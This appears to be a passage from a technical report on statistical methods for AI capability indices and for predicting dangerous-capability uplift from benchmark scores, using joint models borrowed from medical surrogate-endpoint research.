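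The size of the error also changes along the curve, because a system with an expected score of 99 percent can't score much higher. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level and makes the noise shrink towards both ends of the curve. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50 percent, it is 6 points at 90 percent.

### Choosing the origin and the unit

Benchmark scores do not determine where zero lies on the capability scale or how large one unit is. Suppose a system has capability 2 and a benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 1. The expected score depends on the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. Here that is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, so the expected score is 73 percent. Adding 100 to both capability and difficulty gives 1 × (102 − 101), which is still 1. Multiplying both by ten and dividing the slope by ten gives 0.1 × (20 − 10), which is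 also 1. All these versions predict the same scores, so more data cannot distinguish them, and the analyst has to choose one.

The worked example gives θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the reference set. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had a capability of 2.65 on the WinoGrande scale, and neither 2.65 nor 150 means anything by itself. The choice of anchors also affects the published uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have none because their scores are fixed, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to them.

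Sources disagree on whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and suggests that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

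The objection seems right. With a logistic curve, equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but a differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would space the systems differently. The order of the systems is therefore better supported than the distances between them. Epoch AI also warns that other quantities need not be linear in index points. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that AI agents could complete. Evaluators likewise can't assume that a ten-point gain adds the same uplift everywhere on the scale.

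### Missing scores

Most systems have taken only some of the benchmarks. The 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could have produced 6,802 scores, but the data contained 1,324, or about 19 percent. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the available scores, and leaves out the missing ones. Overlap between the benchmarks that different systems took makes a common scale possible. If one system took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect A to C.

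A missing score makes the estimate less certain. If the system in the worked example had not taken benchmark A, its estimated capability would be 0.44 instead of 0.50, and the reliability would fall from 0.875 to 0.73. Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four scores. Its current method also requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after the adjustment for guessing and errors, because scores near either end provide little information about capability. When a benchmark is new and almost every system fails it, its scores also lie on the flat part of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method then probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

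The reason a score is missing matters more. If nobody runs an old, easy test on new systems because they would all pass it, whether the score is missing depends only on capability, and its absence does not bias the estimates. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) assume more generally that, given a system's capabilities, whether a score is missing does not depend on the score itself. They acknowledge that their results could be biased if this assumption fails.

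Selective reporting violates the condition. Developers usually want to publish high scores, and Epoch AI reduces the resulting bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. A developer who wants a system to look safe has an incentive to withhold high scores instead. If the system in the worked example had scored 1.5 on benchmark A and its developer had withheld that result, evaluators would estimate the capability at 0.44 instead of the 1.10 that the full data would give. Refusals can also make the estimate too low if evaluators leave them out and the system refuses the questions that would best reveal a dangerous capability.

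### Indices of general, cyber and biological capability

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives one number per model. It combined about 40 benchmarks when it launched in 2025, and Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The index uses each model's highest score across settings, such as the amount of reasoning, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

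One capability number per model describes benchmark scores fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the fitted curves accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. These figures may be somewhat too high because the same scores were used to fit the curves. Predicting a measure outside the scale is a better test. The scale accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the length of task that AI agents can complete, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Six of those benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had results for at most 13 of the relevant models.

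The index can't always separate leading systems. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90 percent interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps the interval for OpenAI's o3.

The larger problem for estimating dangerous capabilities is that the index draws heavily on mathematics, programming and reasoning, and includes none of WMDP, LAB-Bench, VCT or ABC-Bench. An evaluator could still use it as a proxy for biological uplift, but would be assuming that general capability carries over to biology.

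Indices for particular fields come closer to the target. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates them for mathematics and software engineering by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for its cyber index and fitted the whole set again.

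These indices can't show whether capability in one field is growing faster than capability in general, which matters for risk. Epoch AI scales each index to advance at the same overall pace as the general one, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Even if cyber capability had grown twice as much as other capabilities between those two models, the gap on the cyber index would be 20 points. The cyber index can still show that one model is unusually strong for its generation.

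SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index built with the same method as Epoch's general index. Its dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies and includes over a dozen measures, among them VCT and ABC-Bench. SecureBio runs its tests with identical settings, which removes one source of error that affects scores collected from different developers. This index is probably the published scale closest to the θ that a joint model for biological uplift would need.

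### How many dimensions

Ranking systems by a single number assumes that one system is better than another at everything, apart from error. The exceptions follow patterns. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension dominates the scores. It called the remaining variation "Claudiness", after the model family that shows it most clearly. A system high in Claudiness is good at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics.

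With several dimensions, the factor model becomes

y_k = λ_k1 θ_1 + λ_k2 θ_2 + … + e_k

and the analyst has to decide how many to include. Each extra dimension improves the fit to the existing scores, if only by fitting noise. Statisticians therefore use criteria that subtract a penalty for extra parameters, check predictions on data left out of the fit, or compare the pattern of correlations with patterns in random data.

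Researchers have found different factors behind benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but they had only 29 models and the fit was poor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor explaining 66 percent of the variance, along with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specific knowledge. A factor can only appear if several tests measure it, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that do not cover the full range of abilities.

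How well a single number summarizes capability depends just as much on which systems are included. Suppose that programming skill and biology skill are each the sum of general capability and an independent part with variance 1. If general capability has a variance of 4 across several years of models, the two skills correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If its variance is only 0.25 among the newest systems, the correlation there is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A single number would then rank old and new systems well but be of little use for judging which of today's leading systems is better at biology.

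Benchmarks of safe behaviour need more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 AI models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable questions. They fitted an item response model to each benchmark to score the AI models on it, then looked for factors in the scores of the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The two-factor solution scored 0.88 on a standard index of fit and the three-factor solution scored 0.97, where the usual minimum is 0.95.

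Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). Averaging scores from these three benchmarks therefore cancels out much of what they measure. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The evidence for the third factor is weaker, since a two-factor model scored better on one criterion when the researchers fitted all the questions together. They conclude firmly only that there are at least two factors.

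Most of these benchmarks test a model's willingness rather than its capability, so this result does not mean that dangerous capabilities need three dimensions. But if the goal is to estimate how much help an ordinary user gets, refusals also matter, and a joint model may need separate latent variables for capability and willingness.

In the same study, about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model under test, were enough to rank models on several benchmarks almost as the full tests did (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). This reduced the amount of testing by 97 to 99 percent. However, the questions' parameters are hard to estimate because they are fitted to so few models, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. In AdvBench, the 25 questions that seemed to separate models most sharply in one half of the data kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination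 in the other half. Adding a prior assumption that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68 percent. An analyst who picks questions by their estimated discrimination alone will therefore overestimate the test's precision.

### Capability or model size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. Language models range from under a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and larger models do better on most benchmarks. Human test-takers have no comparable characteristic. When a factor model doesn't include size, a factor that tracks size can easily account for all the scores rising together.

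Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary linear factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance. A curve based on the number of model parameters explained 47 percent of the variation in that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of capability instead of leaving it out. For a single capability, it can be written as

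θ = w log(n) + r

y_k = λ_k θ + e_k

where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size, and r is the part of capability that size does not explain. The full model has five capabilities, each with its own w, and converts the scores so that they follow S-curves. Its three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

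Kearns's own results suggest a different cause, the switch from straight lines to S-curves. When he fitted the S-curve version without the equation for size, its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the dominant factor had already disappeared. Adding the equation made almost no further difference to these shares. It did improve the criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters, but other measures of fit became slightly worse.

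A correlation with model size also doesn't discredit a capability factor by itself. Children's reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age, so a general factor fitted to pupils aged 6 to 16 would largely follow age. Someone comparing teaching methods should remove the effect of age, but someone checking whether a particular child can read a medicine label should not, because older children really do read better. Similarly, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities should not remove the effect of size, because the aim is to find out whether a system can help a novice, even if it can do so only because it is large.

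Size causes problems when it affects the benchmarks and the target differently. Suppose larger models know more facts, but the target depends on giving good practical advice, which improves mainly with better training. A scale that mostly reflects size would then fail to predict which of two equally large models gives more uplift. Kearns's equation helps find such cases because it separates the part of capability that comes from size from the rest.

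### Predicting scores on a new benchmark

If a latent capability is real, it should predict scores on tests that weren't used to estimate it. Kearns compared his model's ability to do this with that of *observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it. Ruan and colleagues instead reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to three numbers per model, and used these to predict performance on more complex tasks. The three numbers captured 96.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and one of them alone captured about 80 percent.

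They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most. Unlike a factor model, it has no error term, so it treats each benchmark's peculiarities as part of capability. In the worked example, the first principal component of benchmarks A, B and C would account for 76 percent of their variance, while the latent capability accounts for (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3 = 65 percent. So a high percentage from principal component analysis is weaker evidence of a common capability than it appears.

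To compare the three methods, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between those capabilities and scores on the omitted task, using the lowest 80 percent of the scores, and predicted the highest 20 percent. Evaluators face a similar problem, because new systems tend to be stronger than those with known results. The average squared error, on the converted scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone.

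The structured model's advantage over the observational scaling law may be due to chance (p = 0.637). It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70 percent of its total advantage came from one task, on ordering events in time. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin. Benchmark scores evidently contain a good deal of information about capability that the number of parameters does not, which also limits how far the dominant factor can be a stand-in for size.

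Cai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in December 2025, combine the same ingredients differently. They group models into families that share an architecture and training method, and assume

θ = α + βx

where α is a set of latent abilities common to the family, and x contains the model's size, the amount of its training data and the product of the two, all on logarithmic scales. Two families can thus get different capabilities from the same resources. Kearns's model has no term for families, but it lets each model depart from the capability that its size predicts. In the model of Cai and colleagues, two members of a family with the same size and the same amount of data have the same latent abilities.

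Cai and colleagues fitted the model to the scores of 285 AI models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They chose four dimensions because a criterion that penalises extra parameters improved little beyond that number. With several dimensions, the analyst has to choose the direction of the axes as well as their origin and unit. For example, the axes "mathematics" and "language" describe a set of scores exactly as well as "overall level" and "mathematics minus language". Cai and colleagues fixed the axes with four anchor benchmarks, each of which depends on only one dimension: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. The names of the dimensions therefore reflect the researchers' choice as well as the data.

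Their method can also give prediction intervals for untested models, which would let a developer estimate a capability before training a larger model in the same family. However, it requires each model's size and amount of training data, and developers of the leading closed models usually publish neither. Kearns's model also requires size. Epoch AI's index needs only benchmark scores, so outside evaluators can apply it to any system they can test.

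A scale with four dimensions may describe benchmark scores better than a scale with one, but it also makes the link to the target harder to estimate. A straight-line link has one slope for each dimension, so an evaluator would have to estimate four slopes from the few systems that people have used in trials. With so little data, one index built from benchmarks close to the target may work better than a fuller description of the system's capabilities.

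## Joining the scale to the target in one model

A capability scale orders systems by their benchmark scores. To predict a target such as laboratory uplift, an analyst also has to estimate how the target changes along the scale. Biostatisticians solved a similar problem when relating a measurement that doctors take at every visit, such as blood pressure, to an event that happens once, such as death. They modeled both as depending on the same unobserved features of the patient and estimated all the relations together.

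### A patient's biomarker and risk of death

Kosa and Erango (2021), in *Joint modeling of blood pressure measurement and survival time of hypertension patients*, used the records of 318 patients at a hospital in Ethiopia, 11 percent of whom died during follow-up. Each patient had several blood pressure readings. A joint model for such data has two submodels. The longitudinal submodel describes the reading y of patient i at time t:

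y_i(t) = m_i(t) + ε_i(t)

m_i(t) = (β_0 + b_0i) + (β_1 + b_1i)t

Here m_i(t) is the patient's true blood pressure and ε_i(t) is measurement error. The constants β_0 and β_1 are the average patient's starting level and trend. The terms b_0i and b_1i, called random effects, are this patient's differences from that average level and trend.

The survival submodel describes the hazard, which is the risk of dying at a given moment for someone still alive. Kosa and Erango modelled survival time directly, but the more common form, which Heege, Greven and colleagues (2026) give in *Modelling longitudinal and time-to-event data*, is

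h_i(t) = h_0(t) exp(γ m_i(t))

where h_0(t) is a baseline hazard and γ (gamma) measures the association. If γ is 0.22, a patient whose true level is one unit higher has e^0.22 = 1.25 times the risk. If γ is zero, the biomarker (the biological measurement, here blood pressure) has no relation to survival. Both submodels contain m_i(t), and therefore the same random effects, which is why statisticians call this a shared-parameter model.

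To fit the model, the analyst looks for the parameters that make the data most probable. Nobody observes the random effects, so the calculation averages over all their possible values:

L = ∏_i ∫ p(T_i, δ_i | b_i) [∏_j p(y_ij | b_i)] p(b_i) db_i

T_i is the time of death or last contact, and δ_i is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. For each possible value of b_i, the formula multiplies the probability of the survival record given that value, the probability of the readings given that value, and how common that value is among patients. The integral adds up the results, and the product over i combines all the patients.

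A simpler method would put the biomarker readings straight into a survival regression. Heege and colleagues point out that this regression treats noisy readings as exact and usually assumes that the biomarker stays constant until the next visit. Modeling the readings separately avoids both problems but has another, because the sickest patients die early and contribute fewer readings. A joint model accounts for this by including deaths and readings in the same likelihood.

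*Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) lists three common ways to connect the submodels. The hazard can depend on the biomarker's current level, its current slope, or the random effects. The connection through the random effects stays constant over time, which makes it the closest to what an AI evaluator needs, because a fixed version of a system doesn't change from month to month.

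### Several noisy biomarkers

Xu and Zeger (2001) extended the joint model to several biomarkers at once in *The Evaluation of Multiple Surrogate Endpoints*. They asked whether this improves conclusions about a treatment's effect, proposed two measures of the gain over a single biomarker, and applied the method to a schizophrenia trial.

A later model by Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Flexible Joint Model for Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and A Time-to-Event Outcome*, is even closer to a capability scale. They studied 215 lung transplant patients, about half of whom developed chronic failure of the transplanted lung. Doctors had measured two proteins, MIG and IP10, in fluid from the lungs. Each protein predicted failure when it was alone in a regression, but neither was statistically significant when both were included. The proteins belong to the same biological pathway and had a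 correlation of 0.6, so the regression could not separate their effects.

Li and colleagues instead assumed that one unobserved process drives both proteins. They fixed MIG's loading at 1 to set the scale, and estimated IP10's at 0.83. The risk of lung failure depended on the shared process, with a γ of 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.42). They used measurements from the first six months to predict failure within two years. Using both proteins reduced the average prediction error by 21 percent, from 0.33 for a joint model with either one alone to 0.26. They report no test on patients outside the original data, so the improvement in new patients could be smaller.

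### From patients to AI systems

The medical model translates to AI almost term by term:

| Medical study | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | AI system |
| Biomarker readings | Benchmark scores |
| Random effects | Latent capability θ |
| Death or another event | Result of the expensive test, z |
| Association γ | Slope β (or ρ, if everything is standardised) |
| Age, sex, treatment | Safeguards, tools, amount of reasoning |

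For system i and benchmark k, the two submodels are

y_ik = λ_k θ_i + e_ik

z_i = α + βθ_i + u_i

and the likelihood is

L = ∏_i ∫ [∏_k p(y_ik | θ_i)] p(z_i | θ_i)^(d_i) p(θ_i) dθ_i

where d_i is 1 if system i has a target result and 0 if it does not. The product over k includes only the benchmarks that the system has taken.

When d_i is 0, the target term becomes 1 and drops out, but the benchmark terms remain, so a system that nobody has used in a trial still helps to estimate the loadings. If 100 systems have benchmark scores and 8 of them have been through trials, all 100 help to estimate how the benchmarks measure capability, and only the relation between capability and the target has to be estimated from the 8 alone. The other 92 provide no direct information about the strength of that relation. An untested system is therefore less informative than a patient who is still alive when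 a medical study ends, because that patient is known to have survived until then.

If the trial counts successes, the analyst can define the target as the change in the log odds of success:

log(p_1/(1 − p_1)) = log(p_0/(1 − p_0)) + z

Here p_0 is the success rate of people without the system and p_1 is the rate with it. If p_0 is 5 percent and z is 1, p_1 is 12.5 percent. The observed counts vary around these rates by chance, which the likelihood also accounts for.

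### The worked example with a target

In the made-up example, benchmarks A, B and C gave a new system an estimated capability of 0.50 with a variance of 0.125. Now add an equally made-up target, standardised so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1 in the reference population:

z = ρθ + u

The variance of u is 1 − ρ². Suppose a system is dangerous if z exceeds 2. Without any benchmark scores, the chance that it is dangerous is 2.3 percent, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than two standard deviations above the mean.

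With the scores, the predicted target is ρ × 0.50, and the variance of the prediction is

ρ² × 0.125 + (1 − ρ²)

With a ρ of 0.9, the predicted target is 0.45. The variance is 0.29, of which 0.10 comes from uncertainty about θ and 0.19 from u, so the standard deviation is 0.54. The threshold is 2.87 standard deviations above the predicted value, and the chance that the target exceeds it is 0.2 percent.

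With a ρ of 0.5, the predicted target is 0.25 and the variance is 0.03 + 0.75 = 0.78, which gives a prediction error of 0.88 and a 2.4 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Three good benchmarks have barely changed the estimate, which was 2.3 percent without them. It rises slightly because the system's above-average score raises the predicted target, and the weak link reduces the uncertainty too little to offset that.

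More benchmarks of the same capability would help only up to a point:

| Benchmarks used | Prediction error, ρ = 0.9 | Prediction error, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C only | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| A only | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C and ten more like C | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.44 | 0.87 |

If unlimited benchmarks confirmed that θ is exactly 0.50, the chance of exceeding the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 percent with the strong link, but only from 2.4 to 2.2 percent with the weak one. These calculations leave out the uncertainty in estimating ρ.

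### What a second surrogate added in medicine

Medical researchers have tested whether a second surrogate improves predictions of a treatment's effect on patients. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, used 13 treatment comparisons in relapsing remitting multiple sclerosis. The target outcome was worsening disability, and the two surrogates were the relapse rate and the number of active lesions on brain scans. For each comparison in turn, the researchers hid the effect on disability and predicted it from that comparison's surrogate results and the other 12 comparisons.

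Adding lesions to relapses narrowed the prediction intervals by 2 percent on average when the model did not restrict how the effects on lesions, relapses and disability were related. It also widened some intervals, including one small study's by 7.5 percent. In a simpler model, which assumed that lesions add no information about disability once the effect on relapses is known, adding lesions narrowed the intervals by 5 percent on average and by up to 10 percent in the larger studies. The simpler model has fewer parameters to estimate, which is an advantage with 13 data points.

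In colorectal cancer, adding a second surrogate did not narrow the prediction intervals overall. Elia, Städler and colleagues (2018), in *Combining tumour response and progression free survival as surrogate endpoints*, predicted effects on survival in 33 trials. When they added tumour shrinkage to the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the intervals became 0.21 percent wider on average, with changes ranging from 2 percent narrower to 4.4 percent wider. In nine trials of drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, the intervals were 2.35 percent narrower, which they thought was probably due to chance. In eight trials of another class of drugs, the intervals were 6.9 percent wider. One possible reason is that effects on tumour shrinkage varied greatly between trials, perhaps because the trials measured it differently.

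These gains are much smaller than the 21 percent in the lung transplant study, although the figures are not directly comparable. The transplant study combined two very noisy measurements of individual patients, and averaging helps a lot with measurements that noisy. An evaluator who combines several good benchmarks already has most of that benefit, so another benchmark will improve predictions mainly if it measures something relevant to the target that the others miss.

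### Related only through the capability

For each value of θ, the likelihood is the probability of the benchmark scores times the probability of the target result. This is correct only if the scores and the target result are independent once θ is known, an assumption called *conditional independence*. Two systems with the same θ must then have the same expected uplift, even if one is much better at biology.

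A biology-specific ability breaks this assumption. Suppose that the target depends on general capability θ and also on a separate biology capability η (eta), which is independent of θ and has a variance of 1:

z = 0.5θ + 0.6η + u

The correlation between θ and the target is still 0.5. Benchmarks A, B and C do not depend on η, but a fourth benchmark, which tests biology, does:

y_4 = 0.5θ + 0.7η + e_4

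The new system scores 1.5 on this benchmark. In a one-factor model, the benchmark would be another noisy measurement of θ, with a loading of 0.5. The estimate of θ would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, and the chance of exceeding the danger threshold would rise only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. In the correct two-factor model, the high score is mostly evidence of biology capability. The predicted target is 0.97, with a prediction error of 0.72, and the chance of exceeding the threshold is 7.7 percent, nearly three times the one-factor figure.

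The benchmark scores would not reveal the mistake, because the biology benchmark correlates with A, B and C at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, exactly as a one-factor model predicts. Only the target results could reveal it. If the biology benchmark were related to the target only through θ, their correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the actual correlation is 0.67. Trials on ten systems would be too few to distinguish these two values reliably. When the true correlation is 0.25, 95 percent of samples of ten have correlations between about −0.45 and 0.76.

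Adding biology benchmarks would reveal the second factor. Two benchmarks like the fourth would correlate at 0.74, while a one-factor model predicts 0.25. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reject a single factor because they had eight safety benchmarks. Their one-factor model had an error of 0.32 on a standard index of fit, where analysts usually want 0.08 or less. Measuring η well would also make the prediction more precise. The prediction error would fall to 0.62 with unlimited benchmarks of both capabilities, compared with 0.87 with unlimited benchmarks of θ alone.

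The model can also connect one proxy directly to the target. Le Coent and colleagues include a direct effect of the surrogate on the final outcome, so that the two can remain related even after accounting for the random effects. For AI, the analyst could add the biology score to the equation for z. The extra term would pick up part of the effect of η, although the score itself doesn't cause uplift. It would also add another coefficient to estimate from the same few trials.

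### Other assumptions

The example also assumes that the target rises in a straight line with capability. Suppose a laboratory task has ten steps, and a novice fails unless the system's advice is adequate at every one. If the advice is adequate at each step 80 percent of the time, the novice completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent the novice's success rate is 35 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. A line fitted to weak systems would underestimate the effect of further improvement. The analyst can use a curve instead, but must also estimate its shape from the trials.

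Normal distributions are another convenient assumption. Li and colleagues tested their model on simulated patients whose random effects followed a lopsided distribution. The estimated association was still close, averaging 0.025 below its true value of 0.3. However, a danger threshold concerns rare, extreme results, which depend much more on the shape of the distribution. In the worked example with a ρ of 0.9, giving the prediction a heavier-tailed distribution (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation) would raise the chance of exceeding the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. With a ρ of 0.5, the chance would stay at 2.4 percent, because the threshold is then fewer standard deviations from the predicted value.

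The likelihood also treats systems as independent. Systems from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may all give more uplift than expected from their capability, or all give less. Eight systems from two model families can therefore provide less information than eight unrelated systems. Adding a term for each family would account for this, if there are enough families to estimate it.

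Finally, the way evaluators choose systems for trials can bias the model's estimates. Choosing them by their benchmark scores causes no bias if those scores are in the model. But if evaluators choose systems because experts who tried them were alarmed by their laboratory advice, the tested systems will tend to have unusually high target results for their capability, and a model fitted to them would overestimate the uplift of other systems.

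### Regressing uplift on benchmark scores

A simpler method is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that Vaccaro and colleagues propose:

U ~ β_1 BM_1 + β_2 BM_2 + … + β_n BM_n

BM_1 to BM_n are benchmark scores, and the weights β_1 to β_n are estimated from systems that already have human trials. The benchmarks can differ for each danger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining instruction-following tests with graduate-level biology exams for biological uplift, and general programming tests with tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for cyber uplift. They also expect the method to encourage researchers to design benchmarks that predict uplift well.

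With unlimited trials, this regression would predict as accurately as the joint model in the worked example. For a ρ of 0.5, it would give benchmarks A, B and C weights of 0.30, 0.14 and 0.09 and predict a target of 0.25, the same as the joint model. But the regression has to learn every weight from the trials, while a joint model learns the benchmarks' relative weights from every system with scores. The joint model then needs the trials only to determine the intercept and slope of the link and the spread around it, however many benchmarks there are.

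In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, no task has published uplift figures from trials of more than three named models. For reconstructing a virus, the only figures are 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. A regression with an intercept and two benchmarks has three coefficients, so it can generally fit three results perfectly even if the benchmark scores are replaced with random numbers. The analyst would then have no way to estimate the prediction error. A joint model with one capability could not estimate a link reliably from three results either, but it would not fit them perfectly by construction.

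Regression also usually leaves out any system that lacks one of the scores, and it treats the scores as exact. When benchmarks are closely related, their individual weights become unstable, as happened with the two proteins in the transplant study.

The regression has the advantage of not requiring the benchmarks and the target to be related only through θ. Given enough trials, it would show that the biology benchmark should get extra weight, which a one-factor joint model never would. The best method therefore depends partly on the number of trials. With a handful, the joint model's restrictions are probably worth the risk, but with dozens the regression is more attractive.

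Medical statisticians use a similar method, the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) treats the estimated index as a candidate surrogate and evaluates it across trials. An AI evaluator could likewise check predicted uplift against new trials before relying on it.

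### Fitting in two stages

An analyst can also estimate every system's capability from the benchmarks first, and then regress the target on those estimates. The first stage may already be done, since Epoch AI and SecureBio publish capability indices. This two-stage fit keeps most of the joint model's data efficiency, because it estimates the benchmark weights from all the systems.

The main weakness of the two-stage approach is that the second stage usually treats the estimated capability as exact. *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction* notes that this makes the estimates too precise. In the worked example with a ρ of 0.9, ignoring the uncertainty in θ would reduce the stated prediction error from 0.54 to 0.44 and the chance of exceeding the threshold from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. With a ρ of 0.5, the chance would fall only from 2.4 percent to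 2.2 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the weak link between θ and the target.

The understatement is smaller if the analyst estimates the prediction error from the tested systems' distances to the regression line, since those distances already include some error in θ. This works well only if the benchmarks measure the new system as precisely as they measured the old ones. A new system with few scores, or with scores near a benchmark's maximum, needs a wider interval. Heege and colleagues mention that the analyst can carry the uncertainty forward by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data or by passing many plausible values of the first-stage estimates to the second stage.

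Most of the simulation studies that Heege and colleagues cite found that an uncorrected two-stage fit gave biased results, while a joint model did not. Stegherr and colleagues, however, found both methods unbiased in one setting, and the two-stage intervals contained the true value at a rate closer to the stated one than the joint model's intervals did. Much of the bias in medical studies comes from patients who die and stop giving readings. Benchmarking of an AI system does not stop because a trial found high uplift, so that source of bias should usually matter less here.

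Computational difficulty is another reason to use two stages. *A Two-Stage Approach for Bayesian Joint Models of Longitudinal and Survival Data* notes that joint models can have too many parameters for the data to determine and take a long time to fit. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to fit their model and 71 hours to estimate its uncertainty by refitting it to 100 resampled data sets. But Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, recommend a one-step joint model partly because a popular two-stage method for cancer trials often fails to produce an estimate. A joint model with one capability per system is simpler than most medical joint models, so computing time is a weak argument against it.

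### When the target distorts the scale

A stronger argument against a joint fit is that information also flows from the target back to the scale. In the linear model, a target result acts like one more benchmark with a loading of ρ. Suppose that a trial of the system in the worked example gives a z of 2.0, and that the analyst's model has a ρ of 0.9. The trial adds 0.81/0.19 = 4.26 to the precision of θ, and 0.9 × 2.0/0.19 = 9.47 to the weighted total of the scores. The estimated capability becomes

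(4.03 + 9.47)/(8.00 + 4.26) = 1.10

The estimate was 0.50 before the trial. If the model is right, the new estimate is better, because the trial contains real information about the system. But the result may have been high because the volunteers were unusually skilled, or the true ρ may be only 0.5, in which case the same result would raise the estimate only to 0.64. In either case the model is wrong, and its estimate of the system's capability is more than twice as high as any of the system's benchmark scores.

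Statisticians call this flow of information *feedback*. *Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models* (2023) explains that even if one part of a joint model is correct, an error in another part can lead to misleading conclusions about the parameters the parts share. For AI, the benchmark part may rest on hundreds of systems and the target part on a handful of trials with different volunteers and tasks. The few trials would barely change the loadings, but they could greatly change the estimated capabilities of the tested systems, which are the only ones that show how capability relates to the target. A plot of those adjusted estimates against the trial results would also make the link look too strong, because each estimate has moved towards its own trial result.

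Drug researchers have the same problem. They often trust their model of how the body absorbs and removes a drug more than their model of what the drug then does, as *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) describes. A common remedy is to *cut the feedback*. The analyst estimates the shared quantities from the trusted part alone, and then estimates the rest given those quantities. For a capability scale this means replacing the joint distribution with

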